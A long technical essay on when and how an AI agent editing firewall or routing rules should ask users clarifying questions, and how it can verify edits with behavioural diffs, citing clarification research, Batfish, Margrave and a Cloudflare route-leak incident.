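An agent can also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing facts after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. They ran more than 6,000 trials with four models on 84 of the task variants from *LHAW*.

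Their reasoning is that a fact loses value as the agent commits itself to actions that depend on it. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact, the value of learning it is at most

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

On the tool-use benchmark, agents solved 40% of the cases when they didn't know the goal of the task and 80% when they had full instructions. Agents that learned the goal after 10% of the steps solved 78%, but those that learned it after 30% solved only 50%, and learning it after 70% didn't help. Learning where to find the input still helped somewhat until about halfway through the steps.

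A missing priority is closest to what the researchers call a constraint, a rule about how to do the work. On the software benchmark, agents solved 56% of the cases when they lacked a constraint, 81% when they learned it after 10% of the steps, and 68% when they learned it after 90%. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that asking about anything after the midpoint is worse than never asking. However, late information about inputs did lower success on the tool-use tasks, from 33% to 25%.

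For a single rule edit, reading the list and computing the conflicts doesn't commit the agent to anything, so C(t) stays near zero until the agent changes the live configuration. The best time to ask is therefore after the analysis and before the change. In a longer job, such as moving 50 rules to a new firewall, many rules may depend on whether "the office" includes quarantined machines, so the agent should ask as soon as the first such conflict appears.

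Models did not choose well when to ask the user on their own. Gulati and colleagues ran 100 sessions with each of three models, all now superseded. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A product can avoid the problem by having ordinary software block the change until the conflict check has run and any open question has an answer.

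### Training agents to ask useful questions

Several groups have trained models to judge when a question is worthwhile. The main difference between their methods is what they reward.

Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Both Ask-F1 and the number of solved tasks rose. A model trained only on SQL tasks also got better at asking questions in software tasks, and vice versa. This gives some reason to hope that the skill carries over to rule lists, which none of these groups trained on.

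CIGAsk, a method by Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, has separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. A model gains a bonus for asking about an ambiguous query and loses the same amount for failing to ask or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for correctly staying silent. To grade the question itself, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer y with and without the user's reply:

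gain = log P(y with the reply) − log P(y without it).

On a set of questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. The untrained model, given a standard prompt that let it choose whether to ask, did so on 33% and 41%, which is worse than asking at random. But because only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, about six in ten of the trained model's questions would be about clear queries. When editing a rule list, an agent can avoid most such questions by calculating whether priority is ambiguous.

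CLEAT, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, comes closest to the cost comparison above. From the same point in a conversation, the training program lets the agent continue several times after asking a certain question and several times without being made to ask it. The value of question z at point h is the difference in average results:

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h),

where Q is the expected result with the question and V the expected result without it. A small controller learns to predict g, and the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value only if that value is positive. Because V includes anything the agent would have asked on its own, the method credits a question only with what it adds.

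This differs from rewarding any new information. If the agent asks what to call the new rule, it learns something it didn't know, but the answer changes no packet's outcome, so the question has no value for the firewall. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten settings, leading the next best method by up to 13.2 percentage points. Its weakness for firewall work is that training needs a measurable result for each attempt, and a payroll host left open by mistake may not affect the result for months.

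In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding questions that merely look good can leave an agent worse off than having no module for asking questions. Without such a module, their agent completed 15.4% of a set of retail and airline tasks. Adding a small module trained to ask questions that made the user's true goal more probable raised this to 17.8%. Using another model's opinion of question quality as the reward instead gave a success rate of 13.2%.

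A useful question must also be one the user can answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that answerable questions about software faults tend to be about behaviour that users can see, not the program's internal state. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for asking relevant, answerable questions, and it matched GPT-5's results while asking 3.0 questions per task to GPT-5's 5.1. The person who asked for N may have no opinion on whether N should come before rule 3, but probably knows whether the whole office should be able to open the payroll system.

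### When nobody answers

If no reply comes, the agent can often make the part of the change that doesn't depend on the answer. Any packet that N permits when placed directly above rule 6 would also be permitted with N at any other position where it works. The agent can therefore install N directly above rule 6, which gives the office its new access to the application servers and leaves the payroll host and the quarantined subnet as they are. It should then report the edit as partly complete, with both questions still open. If the user later wants more access, the agent can add it without having exposed anything in the meantime.

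A new denial usually has no such safe part, because it may block nothing at the lowest position. The agent should then save the edit as a draft and contact another person with authority over the traffic. If the denial is meant to stop an attack in progress, waiting can let the attack continue. A temporary denial at the top may then be better, provided the company has approved such emergency measures in advance and the rule won't lock the administrators out.

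The agent should not treat silence as approval. Bilal and colleagues define each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read, those it may use to write, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as approvals and rollback rules. They also found less evidence that such systems are safe when agents change configurations than when they diagnose faults. If a company requires approval before anyone overrides a security denial, the agent has to wait for it, however confident it is and however long the reply takes.

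## Asking about priority with concrete cases

An agent can settle the conflict between N and rule 3 by asking, "Should an office computer reach the payroll host on port 8080?" To answer, the user only has to know who is supposed to use the payroll system. "Should this rule go above rule 3?" is the most direct question, but a poor one, because the user has to know that the firewall uses first match, that rule 3 denies all traffic to the payroll host, and that rule 2 already makes an exception for port 443. Even then, a "yes" doesn't settle whether N also goes above rule 1.

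The better question describes a distinguishing case, a concrete input that two candidate edits treat differently.

### Distinguishing inputs in program synthesis

The method comes from program synthesis, in which software writes a program from examples or a description. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the simple example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and another returns 1, 3, 4, because it drops every number that occurs twice. Both fit the request, and showing the user the two results is the quickest way to find out which one they meant.

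Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, combined an SMT solver with an "oracle", a source of correct answers, to build programs without loops. Suppose the oracle has given the correct outputs y₁, …, yₙ for inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and program P fits them all. The solver looks for another program P′ and a new input x such that

P′(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, but P′(x) ≠ P(x).

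If the synthesizer finds a second program that fits the known examples but differs from candidate program P on some input x, the oracle gives the correct output for x, which eliminates at least one of the two programs. If it finds no such program, every program that still fits behaves like P, and the synthesizer can stop asking questions. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) describes the approach as useful when a complete specification is unavailable or takes a lot of work to check against.

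A request like the one for N is also an incomplete specification. Here the candidates are lists with N in different positions, the input is a packet, and the user is the oracle. Rule editing is easier than general programming because the agent can list every candidate.

### Two user studies

In 2015, Mayer, Soares and colleagues tested such questions on 29 people, most of whom could program (*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*). Participants highlighted examples of the data they wanted from a text file, and the software wrote a program that generalised from them. One version also described its program in English and let users change parts of it. Another asked users about passages that its candidate programs treated differently, for example whether to highlight "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards".

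People made significantly fewer errors with the questions than with neither aid (p = 0.01), and took about as long. The English description also seemed to reduce errors, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). The study found no significant difference between the two aids, but 27 of the 29 participants used the questions and only 13 used the description. More than 50 other people quit before finishing, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient. The study gives some reason to show users a case instead of a rule's text, mainly because users are more likely to look at the case.

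*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) studied 15 programmers using a system called TiCoder. Each had to find the one correct program among five candidates. Participants who only read and tested the candidates were right 40% of the time. When the system first showed them two inputs, each with a proposed output, and asked whether each output was correct, they were right 84% of the time. When they had to supply the outputs themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than 40%.

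One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. An agent should therefore show the possible outcomes and let the user choose. It should present them neutrally, because Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a wrong answer if the system had proposed one.

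### How Clarify finds the position

Clarify, the prototype by Mondal and colleagues, applies this method to routing policies and access lists. Its full procedure has five steps:

1. A language model works out whether the request concerns an access list or a routing policy, then writes the new rule without seeing the existing list.
2. The model separately restates the request as a short formal specification, which the user checks. Batfish tests the rule against it, and the model corrects any errors, up to a set number of attempts.
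3. Clarify lists the existing rules that overlap the new one.
4. It takes the middle rule in that list and shows the user a case whose outcome depends on whether the new rule goes above or below it.
5. The answer eliminates half of the list. Clarify repeats step 4 on the other half until the remaining positions all behave the same.

Writing the rule in isolation makes it much easier to check, because the user and Batfish have only one rule to examine. But the same model writes both the rule and the specification, so it may misread "the office" the same way in both. Batfish would then find no error, and only the user's check could catch the mistake.

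With k conflicts there are k + 1 possible behaviours, and each answer eliminates about half of those remaining. The search therefore needs at most log₂(k + 1) questions, rounded up, which is 2 for three conflicts, 4 for ten and 7 for a hundred.

Fakhoury and colleagues score a question by dividing the size of the smaller group of candidates it separates by the size of the larger. This score explains why the middle rule is the best place to start. With seven conflicts, a case about the middle one splits the eight candidate behaviours four to four and scores 1, while a case about the top one splits them one to seven and scores 1/7. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding the best question is hard in general and proposes an approximate method. Finding it is easy in an ordered list, because the behaviours follow the order of the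 positions.

### The questions for rule N

N overlaps rules 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the search starts with rule 3. The user might see this:

> An office computer (10.1.7.20) tries to reach the payroll host (10.9.1.10) on port 8080. The firewall blocks this today. After the change, should the connection stay blocked or go through? You can also choose "I don't know".

If the user chooses "stay blocked", N goes below rule 3. Rules 4 and 6 need no question, for the reasons given earlier. If the user chooses "go through", rule 1 is the only conflict left:

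> A quarantined office computer (10.1.5.20) tries to log in remotely to an application server (10.9.1.30, port 22). The firewall blocks this today. After the change, should the login stay blocked or go through? If you aren't sure, you can choose "I don't know".

N then goes between rules 1 and 3 if the login should stay blocked, and above rule 1 if it should go through.

Clarify's example is harder to read. It shows a route with eight attributes, including an artificial next-hop address of 0.0.0.1, and asks whether to permit the route with a new metric or deny it. The old rule would reject the route because of its AS path, the list of networks it has passed through, but the question doesn't single out that attribute. An agent should name what matters in the case and leave out the rest.

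### What the search assumes

If the user keeps the payroll host blocked, the search skips the question about the quarantined subnet. In effect, it uses the answer about payroll for the quarantine too. The worst that can result is a blocked login.

Asking in the other order is more dangerous. An agent that first narrows the list to the two open conflicts has no middle rule to start from, so it might ask about the quarantine first. If the user lets the login through, N goes above rule 1 and opens the payroll host on every TCP port, even though the agent never asked about payroll. In a longer list, the same thing can happen even when the search starts in the middle. If a new permit conflicts with seven denials, placing it above the fourth means it also overrides the fifth, sixth and seventh.

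The search needs only four yes-or-no questions for ten conflicts because it assumes that a single position gives every result the user wants. If the user could want any combination of outcomes, it would need ten questions.

The agent can partly remedy this by showing the user what it has inferred from the search before making the change. For N, it could add, "Quarantined computers will also stay unable to log in to the application servers. Is that right?" This is effectively the second question, so the search saves almost nothing when there are two conflicts.

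### When to use fewer or broader questions

An agent can instead ask one question per conflict and use exception rules if no single position in the order fits all the answers. The next table compares the two approaches, assuming the user answers everything in one sitting. It uses the earlier illustrative figures of 2 minutes to switch attention and 1 minute per answer.

| Conflicts | Binary search, at most | One question per conflict |
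|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 questions, 4 minutes | 2 questions, 4 minutes |
| 10 | 4 questions, 6 minutes | 10 questions, 12 minutes |
| 100 | 7 questions, 9 minutes | 100 questions, 102 minutes |

Binary search loses much of its advantage if the user answers by email or through a ticket, because each question depends on the previous answer. Answering four questions separately, at 3 minutes each, takes the user 12 minutes, the same as answering ten questions sent together, and each reply may take hours to arrive.

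For N, the agent should ask both questions at once. Asking one question per conflict is also worth the time whenever a wrong guess could expose something important, even if there are ten conflicts. Binary search suits long lists in which the conflicts form a ranking, such as routing terms that run from the strictest to the most lenient. It also suits systems in which the agent is not allowed to add exceptions.

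When there are dozens of conflicts and no such ranking, a broader question works better. For example, Xumi, the system by Ding and colleagues, lets the operator say which traffic to protect. One sentence can settle a hundred conflicts, but the operator has to think of the right categories, and a language model has to translate the sentence into rules, a step that a yes-or-no answer about a packet doesn't need. With GPT-4o, Xumi translated 98.5% of requests correctly at the first attempt on a campus network and 90% on a cloud network, and the operator's corrections fixed the rest within three rounds.

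An agent can also group the conflicts itself and show one case from each group. If twelve deny rules each quarantine a different subnet, the agent can use a login from one subnet to represent all twelve, as long as it explains this in the question. Grouping is risky if the rules exist for different reasons. For example, eleven subnets may hold new computers waiting for a routine check, while the twelfth holds infected ones. The agent should therefore group only rules with the same action and the same recorded purpose, and list every rule the answer will affect.

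### Clarify's evaluation

Mondal and colleagues tested Clarify by using it to build the routing policies of a small synthetic network from scratch. For example, the network had to keep two internet providers from reaching each other through it and to prefer one path to a certain service.

| Router | Route maps | Model calls | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| R1 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
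| R2 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 33 | 17 |

That is about 1.2 questions per route map, so the user had few questions to answer. But each route map had only a few terms, and the test did not measure whether network operators would understand the questions or answer them correctly. Mondal and colleagues call the work a "toy demonstration" and say that it needs much more experience with real operators. The model was GPT-4, which is now old.

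The test also doesn't evaluate the binary search, because the prototype compares only the top and bottom of a list. For N, its only options would be to open both the payroll host and the quarantined logins or to open neither, so a user could not open payroll and keep the quarantine. In the example from the first version of the paper by Mondal and colleagues, the tool detected many differences between the two positions but showed the user only one, and the user's answer decided all the others.

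The version published in November 2025 reports the same results and the same two-position prototype. It also describes two limitations: Clarify cannot delete or modify existing rules, and inserting several rules one after another can fail even when a solution exists.

Such a failure can happen with the six-rule list. Suppose N should stay below rule 3. It can go directly below rule 3 or directly above rule 6 with the same result, and the search may pick either. The user then wants to block the office subnet 10.1.8.0/24 from using remote desktop (TCP port 3389) on any server in 10.9.0.0/16, except where rule 5 already allows it. The new denial has to go below rule 5 and above N. That is possible if N is directly above rule 6, but if N is directly below rule 3, it is already above rule 5, and the agent has to move N or write an extra rule.

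### Whether a solver or a model should find the cases

Mondal and colleagues use a model to write the rule. They use a symbolic tool, Batfish, to find the cases, because by then both the inputs and the goal are exact. A symbolic tool can also prove that no difference remains, so the agent knows when to stop asking. A model that reads a list and finds no conflict may have missed one.

TiCoder uses a language model to generate distinguishing inputs. Fakhoury and colleagues call it "inconceivable" for an automatic symbolic engine to do this for general languages such as Python. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, adds that conventional test generators work only for particular languages and need the body of the function, which the system has not yet written. With a simulated user who always answered correctly, the model's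 cases raised the share of tasks in which the system's first suggestion was right by an average of 46 percentage points within five questions.

These objections matter little for a firewall that Batfish can read, because firewall rules are far simpler than Python. They matter more for a product that no symbolic tool supports. For such a product, the model can propose a packet and an ordinary program can run it through both candidate lists, much as TiCoder runs its test cases on every candidate program. The program would reject a packet that both lists treat the same way, but it can't find a conflict that the model overlooked.

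Mondal and colleagues did not test a model in this role, so their argument rests on principle. A current agent could also write its own comparison program, which makes the choice between a model and a solver less stark. Even when a solver does the search, a model is useful for choosing a realistic packet from those the solver allows and describing it in words the user knows.

### Misleading cases and wrong answers

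A solver may return any packet that separates two positions, and some of these packets are bad examples. For the conflict with rule 3, it might return a packet from the quarantined machine 10.1.5.20 to the payroll host on port 8080. Rule 1 covers only port 22, so this is a valid case. But the user may refuse to allow the packet because the machine is in quarantine, and the agent would wrongly conclude that nobody in the office should reach the payroll host. The agent should choose a case where the user has only one possible reason to refuse.

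Even when a case is well chosen, the user's answer may not hold for everything the edit changes. If the user says an office computer may reach the payroll host on port 8080 and the agent moves N above rule 3, 65,534 other ports open as well, including 5432, a common database port. The user may want the office to open a payroll web page but not to read the payroll database directly. The agent should tell the user how far the answer will apply and ask about a second case involving the most sensitive service affected. If the two answers differ, the agent needs exception rules.

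Mayer and colleagues take their cases from the data that the user wants to process, so the cases are familiar to the user. A firewall agent could similarly ask the user about a connection that the firewall logged as blocked last week. It should not rely on the log alone, because the worst case may be a connection that nobody has tried yet.

Users also make mistakes. In TiCoder, one wrong answer eliminates every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. If a user answers "I don't know" for N, the traffic should stay blocked until someone else answers.

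Fewer questions mean fewer chances of a mistake. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 19% with four questions and 40% with ten. But a wrong answer in a binary search can settle several conflicts incorrectly, while a wrong answer to a question about a single conflict affects only that one. The agent also can't detect a mistake from the search itself, since every sequence of answers leads to some position. Listing the outcomes at the end, including those the agent inferred, gives the user a chance to catch mistakes.

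Two answers may also seem to contradict each other. Suppose the user says that 10.1.7.20 may reach the payroll host on port 8080 but 10.1.8.4 may not. One answer may be a mistake, or the second machine may belong to contractors. The agent should show both answers together and ask how the machines differ.

### Who answers, and what to record

A concrete case makes it easier to find the right person to ask. Whoever is responsible for the payroll system should answer the payroll question, and the security team should answer the quarantine question. If the person who requested N answers both, the agent should treat the answers as preferences and get approval separately. It may also need to withhold the questions from that person, because a statement like "the firewall blocks this today" reveals how the company protects its servers.

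TiCoder keeps the cases that users approve with the program as regression tests, which check that later changes don't break it. Lahiri argues that the intent behind a change to existing code includes the code's existing tests and specifications, and lists capturing that intent as an open problem. An agent can do the same on a small scale by recording each case beside the rule. For N, the note might read: "10.1.7.20 to 10.9.1.10, TCP port 8080: keep blocked. Confirmed by the payroll manager, 5 December 2026. Not asked: remote logins from the quarantined subnet, which rule 1 still blocks."

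The note describes the traffic as well as giving a rule number, so its main instruction still makes sense after someone renumbers the list. It also separates the user's answer from what the agent left unchanged. If the security team later asks who decided to keep the quarantine when N was added, they can see from the note that nobody made that decision.

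## Checking an edit before and after it takes effect

Suppose the user has answered both questions about rule N, saying that the payroll host should stay as it is and that quarantined machines should still be unable to log in to the application servers. N therefore belongs below rule 3. The firewall numbers its entries from 10 to 60, and the agent means to enter N as number 35 but sends 25, which puts it between rules 2 and 3. The firewall accepts the command, and the office gets the access it asked for. The office can now also reach the payroll host on every TCP port, except that rule 1 still blocks remote logins by quarantined machines.

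### The behavioural diff

Here, a text diff shows one added line, which differs from the correct edit only in its entry number. A reviewer can see that the rule permits the right traffic, but not which denials it overrides. A text diff can also make a harmless edit look serious. Moving rule 1 to just below rule 3 changes no packet's outcome, but the diff shows one deleted line and one added line.

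The behavioural diff is the set of cases whose outcome changes. If f_old(x) is the outcome of case x under the old list and f_new(x) its outcome under the new one, then

D = {x : f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x)}.

In a firewall, the outcome is either permit or deny. In a routing policy, the outcome also includes any labels and metrics the policy attaches, because two policies can accept the same route but pass it on with different labels or metrics.

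Let R be the set of cases for which the user requested a certain outcome. The agent then has three things to check:

1. Every requested change is in D, so each case in R now has the requested outcome (some may have had it already).
2. Nothing outside R is in D.
3. The new list still meets the standing requirements, such as "the office reaches the payroll host only on port 443".

For N, R contains all TCP packets from the office to the application servers, except packets to the payroll host and remote logins from the quarantined subnet.

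| Check | N as entry 25 | N as entry 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested changes are present | pass | pass |
| Nothing else changes | fail: 10.1.7.20 to 10.9.1.10, port 8080, goes from deny to permit | pass |
| The office reaches the payroll host only on port 443 | fail: the same packet | pass |
| Quarantined machines cannot log in to any server | pass | pass |

An agent that made only the first check would approve the wrong edit. Random tests might also miss the error. With N as entry 25, the outcome changes for about 1.1 trillion combinations of sender, receiver and port, and only 1 in 256 of these combinations involves the payroll host. If the agent tested 100 of these combinations at random, it would have about a two-thirds chance of missing the payroll host.

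The second check works even if nobody has written down any requirements, and *The Margrave Tool for Firewall Analysis* (Nelson, Barratt and colleagues) calls it unrealistic to expect administrators to have formal ones. The third check catches mistaken requests. *An Open Source Solution for Testing NAT'd and Nested iptables Firewalls* (Marmorstein and Kearns, 2005) describes an administrator who allows remote logins to a whole subnet. The edit preserves two standing requirements but breaks a third, that outsiders must never be able to log in to the mail server. It could still pass the second check, because the administrator did ask for logins to that subnet.

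### Comparing two versions with Batfish

Batfish's *Provably safe ACL and firewall rule changes* gives a procedure for such checks. In its example, an engineer wants to permit web traffic on ports 80 and 8080 from 10.10.10.0/24 to 18.18.18.0/27 (a block of 32 addresses). Batfish first searches the old list for any of this traffic that is already permitted and finds none. After the engineer adds two lines, Batfish searches the new list for any of this traffic that is still blocked and again finds none. According to the page, engineers typically stop checking at this point.

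The last step checks whether the old and new lists treat any traffic differently beyond what the edit was meant to change. Batfish finds a packet to 18.18.18.32 on port 80 that the old list denied at line 2020 and the new one permits at line 462. The engineer had typed /26 instead of /27, which doubled the block to 64 addresses. After the correction, the search finds no unintended differences.

An agent could get a false pass from this procedure if it described the intended traffic with N's own condition. The comparison would then find no unintended changes wherever N was placed, because inserting N cannot change the outcome for a packet that N doesn't match. The search for blocked traffic would return the quarantined login that rule 1 denies, and the agent could only eliminate that result by moving N above rule 1. The description must therefore reflect the user's answers by excluding the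 payroll host and the quarantined logins.

Even a simple request needs care because it can be ambiguous. Brown and colleagues note that "set A of hosts should reach set B" can mean that every host in A reaches every host in B, at least one host in A reaches every host in B, every host in A reaches at least one host in B, or at least one host in A reaches at least one host in B.

To compute the comparison, a program can build a binary decision diagram of the packets that each version permits. If these sets are A_old and A_new, then for a firewall

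D = (A_old − A_new) ∪ (A_new − A_old).

The first part contains the packets that lose access, and the second contains those that gain it. Two versions behave identically if and only if their diagrams are the same. Brown and colleagues report that Batfish needs 261 yes-or-no variables to represent a packet's header, whatever the network's size. Batfish puts the destination address first because rules test that field most often and doing so keeps the diagrams small.

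A sample packet shows that something is wrong but not always which rule is at fault. Batfish's *Differential Questions* describes the compareFilters query, which returns pairs of lines, one from each version, that match a common packet but have different actions. With N as entry 25, the result should pair N with rule 6, as the user wanted, and with rule 3, which is the error. Batfish's *Safely refactoring ACLs and firewall rules* uses the same query to check a list after somebody has removed supposedly unnecessary denials.

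### Margrave's change-impact analysis

Margrave, the tool by Nelson and colleagues, looks for packets that one version permits and the other does not. It can also find packets whose deciding rule changes while the outcome stays the same. If N were entry 15, above rule 2, it would match the office's traffic on port 443 first. The traffic would still get through, but anyone who monitored rule 2's log or counter would see it stop recording new matches.

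The paper's example shows how easy it is to get order wrong. An access list first denies all traffic from the machine 10.1.1.2, then permits web traffic from anyone to a certain server. A new rule denies web traffic from 10.1.1.2 to that server, and Margrave correctly reports no change, because the first rule already blocks it. If the new rule denies 10.1.1.3 instead, the paper reports that this machine loses access. That result is right only if the new rule goes above the permit, but the printed line numbers put it below, where it would have no effect because the first matching rule applies.

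Margrave translates the policies and the question into logic and uses a solver to find concrete packets. The solver can consider only a limited number of objects, such as addresses and ports. For a question like "is there a packet that...", Margrave can calculate how many objects are enough, so its answer is exhaustive. For a question such as whether every host can reach some other machine, it may have to use a fixed limit, six by default, in which case it warns the user that it may have missed something. On a company firewall with over 1,000 rules, each query took seconds.

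Margrave can also follow a packet through several devices. In one example, a manager cannot get online even though the outer firewall permits web access from the manager's computer, 192.168.1.2. An inner firewall has already changed the sender's address to 10.1.1.1, so that rule never matches. A careless repair could give contractors and other employees the same access. Comparing the outer firewall's behavior before and after the edit might not reveal this, so the agent has to compare outcomes across the whole path.

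### Cloud networks and the limits of the models

Some of these methods also work on cloud networks. Brown and colleagues report that Batfish can model AWS networks and that Oracle's cloud tool, Network Path Analyzer, runs on Batfish. SecGuru does similar work on Microsoft's Azure network. Access policies, which govern who may use which resource, have their own analysers.

When Batfish finds no difference, it has proved that the edit doesn't change what happens to any packet in the searched range, provided its model of the device is right. Brown and colleagues found that errors in the model came mostly from behaviour that vendors don't document. For example, a router may be configured to filter a neighbour's routes with a policy that doesn't exist, and the manual may not specify whether the router then accepts all the routes or none. The Batfish team now builds small test networks with real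 device software and checks the model against them daily.

Margrave does not model OSPF routing, inspection of packet contents or most forms of dynamic address translation. It can therefore report no difference between two versions that behave differently on a firewall that identifies applications by packet contents.

A check can also report violations that are real but don't matter. Brown and colleagues give the example of packets with forged sender addresses, which the network drops anyway, and warn that many such reports can hide a real problem. An agent should use a stated rule to set these cases aside, rather than judging each one, because it might otherwise dismiss the payroll packet too.

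An agent should check replies as well as requests. Nelson and colleagues analysed a forum post by someone whose servers couldn't reach the internet. The firewall let the servers' requests out but blocked the replies, because its incoming rules accepted only a few destination ports and the replies came back to others. A comparison limited to outgoing requests would have missed the problem.

### Deleting and moving rules

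When an agent deletes a rule, the next matching rule decides each packet the deleted rule used to decide, so an outcome changes only if that next rule has a different action. Rule 3 is redundant in the original six-rule list, but once N is in place as entry 35, deleting rule 3 opens the payroll host to the office. The agent therefore has to compute the behavioural diff against the current list, even if someone approved the same deletion last month.

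Rule 2 is still needed, even though N permits everything that rule 2 permits. Rule 3 comes between them, so without rule 2 the office would lose access to port 443 on the payroll host. Deleting rule 2 would therefore be a mistake, although Batfish suggests that an engineer who finds intended traffic already getting through may want to delete the lines that permit it.

Moving a rule means deleting it and inserting it elsewhere. Only the rules it passes can cause a change in the outcome, as rule 2 does when rule 3 moves above it, so a reviewer can start with those.

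### Removing a condition and changing a shared group

A rule with several conditions usually matches only cases that meet all of them. Removing a condition therefore makes the rule match more cases, or at least no fewer. If an agent removes "TCP port 443" from rule 2, the rule permits all traffic from the office to the application servers, including the payroll host.

Multiple values in one condition are usually alternatives. A condition that lists ports 443 and 8080 matches either port, so removing 8080 narrows the rule. But if the agent then removes 443 as well, many systems treat the missing condition as "any port", which broadens the rule.

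Many products also let rules refer to a named group of addresses. Suppose rules 2, 4, 5 and N refer to a group called "office", and a user wants staff at a new branch, 10.2.0.0/16, to reach the application servers. Adding the branch to the group changes four rules at once. The branch also gets web access to the payroll host through rule 2 and access to every TCP port on the second server network through rule 5. Rule 1 refers to a subnet, not the group, so it will not stop remote logins from an infected machine at the branch.

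A text diff of the rule list doesn't show a change to a group that the rules refer to. Before changing a group, an agent should find every list that refers to it, on every device, and compare each list's outcomes with and without the change. If the branch needs only the application servers, giving it a separate rule is safer.

### The Cloudflare route leak of 22 January 2026

In January 2026, Cloudflare accidentally removed a condition, and its network briefly attracted traffic it was not meant to carry (Herdes and Strickx, 2026, *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*). The change came through the company's ordinary policy automation, and Herdes and Strickx mention no AI agent.

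Cloudflare had been forwarding some traffic for a data centre in Bogotá through Miami. After upgrades made this unnecessary, engineers wanted the Miami router to stop announcing the Bogotá prefixes. The automation deleted one line, a reference to the list of those prefixes, from each of nine policies that control what the router announces to other networks.

The term that announced the prefixes required a route to be on the Bogotá list and to have the type "internal". Removing the list left only the second condition. On Juniper routers, "internal" covers every route type that is not external, including routes that Cloudflare's own routers pass to each other over BGP. So the term accepted every IPv6 prefix that Cloudflare shares across its backbone, and the router announced them all to its neighbours in Miami.

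Many of those routes belonged to other companies. Cloudflare had learned some from Meta, a peer with which it exchanges traffic directly. Networks should pass a peer's routes on only to their customers. The Miami router announced Meta's routes to Lumen, one of the providers that connect Cloudflare to the rest of the internet, so traffic to Meta that should have taken other paths could pass through Cloudflare. Engineers call this a route leak.

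Heavy traffic into Miami congested the link to Atlanta, which slowed some customers' traffic and dropped some of it. The router's firewall filters accept only traffic for Cloudflare and its customers, so they discarded much of the other traffic, about 12 gigabits per second at the peak.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:52 | Engineers merge the change into the automation's code |
| 20:25 | The automation runs on one Miami router and the leak begins |
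| 20:40 | The network team starts to investigate |
| 20:50 | An operator reverses the change by hand and pauses the automation, which ends the leak |
| 21:47 | Engineers remove the change from the code |
| 22:40 | The automation resumes on the router |

Pausing the automation mattered, because the faulty change stayed in the code for almost another hour and a new run could have restored it.

Herdes and Strickx write that the change "looks innocent at a glance", but its behavioural diff would have failed all three checks. The edit did not do what the engineers wanted, because every route that met both old conditions also met the remaining one, so the term still accepted the Bogotá prefixes. The diff would have contained thousands of unrelated routes, or at least one of Meta's. The change would also have violated a standing requirement never to announce a peer's routes to a provider.

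Cloudflare planned to repair the automation and to add explicit rejections of routes learned from peers and providers. These rejections build the standing requirement into the policy, but they work only if they come before the terms that accept routes. The company also planned automatic checks for empty or erroneous terms. A check only for empty terms would have missed the faulty term in this case, because it still had a condition.

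### Applying the edit to the list that the agent checked

A proof about N applies only to the list that the agent analysed. If a colleague has since inserted a rule or renumbered the entries, entry 35 may be in a different position. The agent should save a copy of the list when reading it, compare that copy with the running list just before making the change, and repeat the checks if the two lists differ.

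Even then, someone may make a change in the last few seconds, so a lock is better where the product offers one. On Juniper routers, users edit a candidate configuration and then "commit" it to make it active. By default, all users share one candidate, and Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* warns that a commit activates everyone's pending changes. An agent that commits N could therefore activate a colleague's half-finished edit. In private mode, the agent commits only its own changes, but others can still commit theirs first, so the resulting list may not be the one it checked. Exclusive mode prevents others from committing until the agent finishes.

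### Intermediate states

An edit that needs several commands creates intermediate lists, which can be dangerous even if the first and last lists are correct. In the version of the edit that puts exceptions A and B at the top, followed by N, entering N first leaves the payroll host open until both exceptions are in place. The agent should enter the exceptions first, since they change nothing until N is added. To undo the edit, it should remove N first.

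Zhang, Winslett and Gunter (2007) show in *On the Safety and Efficiency of Firewall Policy Deployment* that simple ways of installing a policy can let in forbidden traffic or cut off legitimate traffic during the installation. They also prove that some widely used editing commands do not always allow a safe sequence of edits. For example, if a firewall adds new rules only at the end and refuses duplicates, an agent can put a new denial above rule 5 only by deleting rule 5 and entering it again after the denial. The office loses access to the second server network until rule 5 is restored. Even when a safe sequence exists, it can be hard to design. *Safe and Efficient Strategies for Updating Firewall Policies* reports that previously published strategies had serious flaws that led to security breaches.

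Replacing the whole list in one step avoids the problem on a single device. According to the nftables wiki's *Atomic rule replacement*, nftables, the newer Linux firewall software, builds the new rules in memory beside the old ones and then swaps them. A script of separate iptables commands, the older method, leaves the firewall partly configured for a fraction of a second. If an nftables script contains an error, none of it takes effect, according to Red Hat's *Getting Started with nftables*.

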